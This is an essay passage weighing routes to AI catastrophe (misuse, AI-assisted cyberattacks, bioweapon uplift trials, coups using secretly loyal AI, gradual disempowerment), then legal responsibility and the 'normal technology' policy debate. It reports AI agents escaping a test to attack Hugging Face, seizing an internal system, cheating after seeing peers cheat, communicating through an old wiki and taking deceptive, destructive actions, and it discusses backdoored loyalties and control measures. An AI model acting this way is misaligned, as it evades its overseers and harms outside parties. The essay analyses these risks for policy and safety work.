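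Three routes to catastrophe don't seem to require a rogue AI. People could misuse AI to cause harm on a huge scale, a small group could use it to seize power, or societies could gradually hand over control to AI without anyone deciding to.

### The rise in cyberattacks

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

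Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes how these attacks work. Attackers take software originally built for authorised security tests, which lets AI agents probe a company's computers, and combine it with a cheap open model or illegally resold access to a commercial one. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run.

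Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report a personal data breach to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The figures come from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
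|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Reports of breaches rose fivefold between September and October, but the number of attacks may not have risen as much, because when somebody breaks into a cloud provider, every company that stored data there may file a report. However, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is higher. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches probably involved AI tools, but doesn't estimate how many.

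The NCSC's account of these attacks closely matches the amplifier view. It found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap". Experts in Japan said slow decisions inside organisations were letting the damage spread, according to News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*.

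On 1 December 2026, a week after the NCSC's statement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test that gave reason to doubt how long good practice would be enough. In the test, called Zero Energy, AI models tried to break into a simulated company network that followed many recommended practices and had no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind July's attack on Hugging Face, never succeeded.

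The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it also expects freely available models to reach similar ability during 2027, and it now advises organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. The attacker's malice would still be a human failing, but a small firm that can't install an update overnight hasn't failed in any ordinary sense.

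AI also helps defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But a senior NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

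Stealing customer records is far from causing mass death. Most criminals want money, and someone who demands a ransom needs a victim who is still able to pay. Attacks on hospitals, water or electricity could kill people, and the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But to kill catastrophic numbers of people, attackers would have to disable essential services in many places at once, for longer than people could manage without them. None of the attacks the NCSC or the Japanese commission described came close to that.

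### The biology trial

A pandemic could cause mass death more directly, because a virus spreads without further help. Many researchers therefore worry that AI could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this concern in a real laboratory.

The study's 153 participants were recruited in the Boston area and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests.

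Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. The models often got technical details wrong that a novice couldn't check.

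This is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 didn't turn novices into virologists, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few people succeeded that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

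The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is also weak evidence about people who already have some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the trial left out several obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An attacker would also have to want a pandemic, which could kill the attacker's own family. This is the weakest point in the argument for catastrophe through misuse, which depends on the very few people who want a pandemic acquiring an ability that nearly all of them now lack.

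### When more of the same becomes something different

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general argument for why amplifying human failures might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that, by default, destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons turned out not to be one, partly because they require materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb in a kitchen.

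He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no world authority can reliably stop states from doing them. People's motives also vary so much that a few people would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

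Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could. That makes 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If one person in a million has the means, and the means are no more common among the malicious, the expected number of people with both the will and the means is 0.0008. If one in a thousand has the means, the number is 0.8, and if one in a hundred does, it is 8. Wider access to the means would therefore turn a very unlikely attack into one that somebody will probably carry out, even if nobody becomes more malicious.

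Projects with several steps can cross a threshold in a similar way. A novice with a 20% chance of completing each of five independent steps has about a one in 3,000 chance of completing them all. If AI doubles the chance at each step to 40%, the novice's overall chance rises to about one in 100, and if it doubles again to 80%, to about one in three. Real steps aren't independent, and the biology trial showed no sign of this compounding. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks about 1.3 times as likely, which was no larger than the increase for a single task. The calculation still shows why a small effect from one generation of models doesn't rule out a large effect from the next.

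Defences have thresholds too. Suppose a country's security firms can deal with 100 break-ins a week. Every victim still gets help if the number rises from 60 to 90, but if it then rises to 120, the queue grows by 20 a week. By the tenth week, new victims wait two weeks while intruders remain in their systems. Some firms may already be near that point. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some can't keep up with demand, though others in the industry disagree.

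The multiplier k varies here, as it does in the invented benefits office. Near a threshold, a slightly better technology or a slightly worse institution can produce far more harm. The human failure is the same kind as before, but anyone extrapolating from earlier incidents would badly underestimate the harm.

Bostrom hypothesizes, but does not prove, that there is some possible technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. People with rare skills may be less inclined than others to mass murder, and societies also invent defenses such as vaccines and better locks. The protections he proposes include surveillance thorough enough to stop a lone attacker in time and a world authority strong enough to restrain any state. Bostrom acknowledges that these could help a tyrant, so using them to prevent misuse might make a concentration of power more likely.

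### Seizing power without many helpers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government and sent troops into Moscow. The coup collapsed on its third day, after an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, a small group could take and keep power without persuading many people to help. They identify three dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside a developer could train systems with a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden as those systems spread through the government and armed forces. A few people could keep the most capable systems to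 themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part or expose it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of doing so, a plot that needs 100 people has only about a 0.6% chance that everyone goes along. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60%. In reality, people watch one another before they decide, so one soldier's refusal may encourage the next, making large plots even more fragile.

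The evidence for parts of this argument is reasonably good. Many coups have failed because people refused to cooperate, and Robodebt showed on a small scale that an automated department needs fewer people to go along with a bad order. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite reports that AI surveillance had spread to many countries by 2019, which increases what governments know about their citizens. They also describe how large companies can resist a state. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. That dispute was far less serious than a coup, and it ended in a negotiated agreement.

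The argument is weaker on the use of force. AI can already do much of a government's paperwork and planning, but holding a capital city still takes armed people, or robots that can replace them. Other groups would also have AI systems, and might use them to uncover a plot or resist it. Davidson and colleagues would reply that plotters only need to replace enough soldiers that refusals no longer matter. They also think one developer might be far ahead of everyone else for a time. Both are plausible, but nobody has yet observed either.

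This route to catastrophe would become easier if researchers solved misalignment. A ruler couldn't depend on an army of AI systems that might pursue their own goals, but could depend on perfectly obedient systems to follow illegal orders as readily as legal ones. Someone who is confident that developers will learn to control AI therefore has more reason to worry about who will instruct it.

A secret loyalty also fits both views of AI risk. It is a form of misuse because a person chose it. But to everyone else it would look like misalignment, since the system would be pursuing an aim its users didn't know about. Inspectors would need much the same techniques to find it as they would to find misalignment.

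### A slow loss of control

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems come to fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

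Kulveit and colleagues think a series of steps that might each look sensible could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps in extinction, even if no AI system ever tries to take over. For example, a company replaces its analysts with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then collects more of its tax from companies that run on AI and less from wages, so it loses less when workers are unhappy. The companies can also spend part of their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them. The researchers emphasise that these changes reinforce one another, so people may be unable to use their votes to repair the economy, or their spending to repair politics.

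In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. In one of the paper's scenarios, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption wear down trust and institutions until society collapses from a shock it would once have survived. The shock needn't involve AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly treat AI as a possible "risk factor", the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead countries to build and use worse weapons.

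The evidence for gradual disempowerment consists mostly of analogies. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing citizens and, in many cases, are less accountable to them. Political scientists dispute how far oil is the cause, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The comparison suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state depends less on its citizens economically, but it is less reassuring about weak institutions.

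A fair objection is that people would still own the AI systems and elect the governments that regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that property and voting rights exist only as long as institutions enforce them. A second objection is that aligned AI systems would warn people about the danger and help them coordinate against it. That might work, but a company that received the warning would still lose business if it alone stopped automating.

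Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. To complete the argument, someone would have to explain why people would lose all three and could never get them back. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is also hard to test, since almost any harm from AI could count as another step towards collapse. Researchers could make it more testable by tracking whether people are keeping the means to recover. For example, they could ask how long a benefits office would take to resume work by hand if it had to switch off its AI system.

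This route may also not amplify a human failure at all. A manager who buys cheaper software is doing the job competently, and so hasn't failed under the narrow definition of failure. Governments may have failed if they saw the danger and could have agreed on limits but didn't. If they couldn't have foreseen the danger or couldn't have agreed on limits, the harm would belong to A, the part that remains without any failure. A could therefore be large even if no AI pursued a goal of its own.

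### Groups of AI agents with familiar faults

Groups of AI agents can also fail in some of the same ways as human teams. In Vaid's experiments, agents usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. During July's attack on Hugging Face, one agent cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

A group of AI agents can fail even when each agent does its job well. If the agents work for different people who share a resource, each may take as much as its owner wants, and together they may take too much.

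A hypothetical fishery shows how AI agents that each faithfully serve one person can have this effect. Ten people fish the same lake, and each extra boat earns its owner $500 but costs all ten people, including the owner, $100 each in lost fish. The owner gains $400, so an agent that serves only the owner will send the boat. An agent that serves all ten will not send it, because the group loses $500. If all ten people have their own agents and each agent sends a boat, everyone ends up $500 worse off.

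The fishery example only partly fits the amplifier view. People overfish without AI, and agents could help them do it faster, but nobody in the example is careless or malicious. It doesn't fit the independent-cause view well either, because an agent that sends an extra boat is doing what its owner wants. Tests that examine one agent at a time could miss the problem.

Some fishing communities have protected their waters with quotas and agreed rules, and similar rules might work for AI agents. If so, people's experience with institutions would remain useful even when agents do the work. It isn't clear, though, that such rules would work for a whole economy of agents with competing owners. Replacing those agents with one that serves everybody would remove the conflict between them, but whoever controlled it would have the kind of power that Davidson and colleagues fear.

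## Who answers for the harm on each view?

In the imagined fishery, ten owners lost money although none of them had done anything clearly wrong. A single AI system can also leave people unsure whom to blame if it does something nobody asked for or expected. On the amplifier view, there is usually a person or company whose failure explains the harm. On the independent-cause view, the harm began in the machine, but this excuses those people and companies less than it seems to.

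### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) contains the best-known version of this excuse. Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and could have acted differently. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the candle's owner is responsible because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

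Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that keeps adjusting to how people move around an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift's maker wrote a program that works well on average, but could not have predicted this delay because the lift has since changed its own settings. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to deserve the blame. He also thought society would not give them up, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

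He described programmers losing control in stages. They can't read what a neural network has learned, a system that learns by trial and error must make errors, and an agent may act where its maker can't see it. Today's models mostly stop learning before release, which removes part of the problem. The rest of the problem was evident in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI neither ordered nor noticed at the time.

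The main reply is that people choose to release unpredictable systems and can answer for that choice. Suppose a company sells 10,000 robot dogs, and its tests suggest that each has a one in 1,000 chance of hurting a child in a year. The company can't know which dogs will hurt which children, but it should expect about ten injuries a year. It decides whether to sell the dogs, how fast they can run and what to tell parents.

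Matthias came close to this reply in a footnote, where he allowed that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He called that "a different point" because it concerns the sale and not the particular delay. But we often want somebody to answer for the sale. Matthias also dismissed statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. Blame doesn't require such precise foresight, since we blame drunk drivers even though they don't know which pedestrian they are endangering.

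The reply doesn't cover every case. If competent tests gave no sign of a kind of harm, releasing the system may have been reasonable, and blaming the maker would be unfair. Somebody can still owe compensation without deserving blame, as when an employer who did nothing wrong pays for an injury an employee caused at work. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

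A developer that accepts the independent-cause view also has less of an excuse than one that doesn't. A laboratory might be honestly surprised when its system attacked another company if it had reasonably believed it was building a tool, but not if its own staff had warned of such behaviour.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the technology. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

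In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane without the computers' protection against a stall. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Its nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. At one point two pilots were moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel the other's movements. All 228 people on board died.

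American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only be the pilot's fault.

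DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both said they would appeal. The ruling may assign blame fairly, but it would be an incomplete account of the causes, because the pilots could have saved the plane by lowering its nose in time.

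In 2019, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the fatal crash of one of its self-driving cars in 2018, although its engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver seems to have been at fault, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then reacting within seconds, and Uber's safety plan relied on someone doing that.

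AI agents could put many more people in this position. An employee who has one hour a day to approve 600 of an agent's actions has six seconds for each. When one of those actions turns out badly, the company can say that a human approved it.

### An agent in court, a tool in the user's hands

A small Canadian case shows both ways of shifting blame. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot said that passengers could claim the discount for bereaved relatives up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount after travelling. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow this.

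In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The British Columbia tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Treating the chatbot as an agent in this way would leave nobody to pay. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, which implies that the chatbot was a tool the customer had used carelessly. The tribunal rejected both arguments, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small claims tribunal.

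Companies with more at stake have also pointed to users. Tesla blamed a reckless driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, and OpenAI, in its answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, attributed the death partly to the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Users are sometimes at fault, so courts can't dismiss this argument outright, but they can ask whether the company encouraged the use it now complains about. Elish quotes Elon Musk telling Tesla drivers in 2015 that the car was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while insisting that they keep their hands on the wheel.

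### What lawmakers have changed

California has dealt with the first argument directly. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. Defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Matthias's gap therefore remains when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

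Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Its rules are due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers also answer for defects that arise later through updates under their control, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

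This would help in one of Matthias's two examples. The child's family could claim for the injury from the robot pet, but the executive could not use the directive to recover the cost of a missed meeting, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If the technology is too complex for the family to prove exactly what went wrong, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the family has shown it is likely. Courts elsewhere can sometimes reason similarly. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says a court may infer fault just because a self-driving car ran a red light, without examining its data.

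Under the directive, makers can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit this defence. This exception matters for the independent-cause view because the harm it covers is close to A, the harm that remains when people do everything they know how to do. The victims of such harm may therefore have to bear the cost themselves.

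### After the attack on Hugging Face

No court has yet decided who answers for the attack of July 2026. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being. He wanted changes to American law instead.

Criminal law fits the case badly. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. In August, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court had ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder. They suggested that prosecutors could argue recklessness, since OpenAI had switched off safeguards while the agents still had a link to the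 outside world. But the provision they cite punishes reckless damage that follows from intentional access, so a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody meant to get in.

Cohen and colleagues also cite Robert Morris, who released a program in 1988 that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. But Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. In Britain, where the hacking law dates from 1990, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether releasing such an AI system recklessly or negligently should be a crime.

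Civil law has moved faster because courts can examine a company's conduct without finding that anyone intended the result. On 29 September, a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. The group wants a court order against practices that let agents harm outsiders, and according to Lotz, it argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

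California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state wants an order to stop the harm, repayment of improper gains and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. Even if that is true, it is a stronger reason to sue other laboratories as well than to drop this suit. Both cases are at an early stage.

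Other officials have asked for information, through a joint demand by 15 states (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*) and a subpoena from Alabama (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). These demands matter because victims can't hold anybody to account until they know whose system harmed them, and Hugging Face had to wait a week to find out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing such information. Some existing duties apply even without a human culprit. Under British and EU law, a personal data breach depends on a failure of security and its consequences, and can be accidental (HSF Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers*,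 2026).

The state's case combines the two views. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses stories of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" from OpenAI's decisions. It also says that the models behave unpredictably and often take destructive, deceptive and adversarial actions to complete their tasks. These claims are compatible because the state says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and the more dangerous they were in themselves, the worse it was to test them without proper oversight. The state adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which, if true, would make it hard for the company to call the next escape a surprise.

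Legal liability has a limit, though, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $1,000 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 trillion, but the company can expect to lose only $10 billion, a thousandth as much. The company might be completely to blame for the disaster and still have had too little financial reason to avoid it, and if the disaster caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

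### Why blame doesn't settle the cause

Either view is compatible with somebody being clearly to blame, and either is compatible with nobody being:

| | Somebody is clearly to blame | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm begins with people** | Officials raise unlawful debts after their own lawyers' warnings | Thousands of managers each buy cheaper software, and people gradually lose influence |
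| **The harm begins with the AI system** | A laboratory resumes testing after its agents have seized an internal system, and they attack another company | A laboratory runs every known test, and its system does something no one had reason to expect |

Suppose a man brings a tiger to town and it kills somebody. The tiger's hunger explains the attack better than anything the man wanted. He is still answerable, and in many countries he would have to pay damages however careful he had been. A court can hold him liable without finding that tigers are harmless in good hands. If the cage was badly locked, a more careful owner could have prevented the death. If nobody knows how to build a cage that will hold a tiger, careful owners won't be enough, and the man is still to blame for bringing it.

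## What does each view tell governments and developers to do first?

Two essays from 2025 give opposite answers about what governments and AI developers should do first. One blames harm on careless people and institutions, and recommends inspecting their safeguards. The other argues that no current safeguards can contain advanced AI, and recommends holding off on advanced AI until someone invents better ones.

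### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the most developed policy case for treating AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect the most important harms to come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, with AI acting as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society".

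Researchers who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop any system from gaining much power, however capable it is. Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. Developers can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and add a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses a limit.

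They would also put defenses against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse such requests will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters and browser warnings work no matter who wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls on chips or a ban on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. If only a few companies supply models, one flaw can affect everybody, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Above all, central control concentrates power. If AI turns out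 to be a normal technology, measures designed to contain a superintelligence could worsen the risks that Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously.

In September 2025 they clarified the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and that the effects of chatbots' sycophancy had surprised most observers. They said resilience should cover diffuse harms like these as well as catastrophes. They also claimed that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they acknowledged that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

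### The case for treating AI as abnormal

The main reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Scott Alexander, who had answered Ted Chiang's essay on capitalism, co-wrote the reply. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years.

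**Control.** AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give developers more time. It doubts they will work once AI is well beyond that level, just as a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore don't rely on computer security alone, and also make sure that their own officers aren't working for the enemy. Similarly, developers need AI systems whose goals don't lead them to attack their developers. Using AI for defence won't help much if the defending system also has the wrong goals.

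The analogy is persuasive for a system as capable as a state agency, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any system will get that far ahead of people with AI tools of their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fall in between. Ordinary security would have kept them from getting the exposed credentials they used, but hundreds of them worked together unnoticed for days.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, because no measurement can settle whether a war will happen. They also think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters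 have no similar past events or precise model to work from.

AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are similarly uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. No one has a precise model of how AI will erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor worry about it. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some people thought a Covid pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for.

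Suppose a strict licensing rule would prevent 100 units of harm if AI can escape human control, but cause 10 units by concentrating power if it can't. The rule is worth adopting if the chance that AI can escape is above about 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this kind of calculation settles little when estimates of that chance differ by orders of magnitude. But a government that rejects the rule is also acting as if the chance is below about 9%, and uncertainty about the risk doesn't justify treating it as zero.

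Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for what comes after the advanced AI they describe, comparing the task to trying to foresee electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. AI Futures Project guesses that this comparison would put the next stage 50 to 100 years away, but argues that people should start preparing anyway. Earlier generations could have made climate change and antibiotic resistance much easier to deal with by acting sooner.

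The disagreement is partly about how much warning people will get. Narayanan and Kapoor are planning an early-warning system to detect when AI agents reach important levels of ability. It will help only if it gives governments enough time to respond. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025.

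### How their predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. One could count the test as deployment inside the company, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to concentrate on deployment has to cover laboratories as well as products.

They also predicted that a robot that stole to finish an errand would immediately be shut down and redesigned. OpenAI's staff found agents in control of an internal system in early July and resumed testing within days. The expected reaction came later, after the damage, when the company paused its training and held back a model.

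Control has also proved harder than they suggested. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention other cases, including agents that communicated through an old wiki and agents that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. They describe their position as a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers, who largely see the incidents as a crisis of alignment. OpenAI detected September's escape much faster than July's without any scientific breakthrough in between, which counts in their favour.

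Their record on cyberattacks is mixed. They expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, but a senior official at Britain's NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term. However, their advice to strengthen defences outside the model gains support from the NCSC's finding that good security practice would stop nearly all the recent attacks. Their view that AI researchers were nowhere close to building self-improving systems now looks overconfident, since leading models can carry out research projects.

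AI Futures Project expected control to become harder as systems grew more capable. OpenAI's two escapes fit this, although human mistakes contributed to both. It also expected companies' own models to become dangerous long before openly available ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But openly available models may catch up during 2027 if the NCSC is right about them. The period for AI Futures Project's central forecast, a rapid loop of self-improvement, runs until about 2035.

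In 2021, one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor called its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought the forecast was mostly wrong about social effects, which Kokotajlo conceded. Policy depends heavily on those effects, so accurate technical predictions are only a partial reason to trust the group's advice.

### What each view puts first

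The table gives the usual priorities on each side, though few people hold every position in a column.

| | Amplifier view | Independent-cause view |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | People and institutions misuse or mismanage a powerful tool | Developers can't reliably choose or check what a capable system pursues |
| First measures | Stronger institutions, better security, rules for particular uses | Alignment research, containment, limits on the most capable systems |
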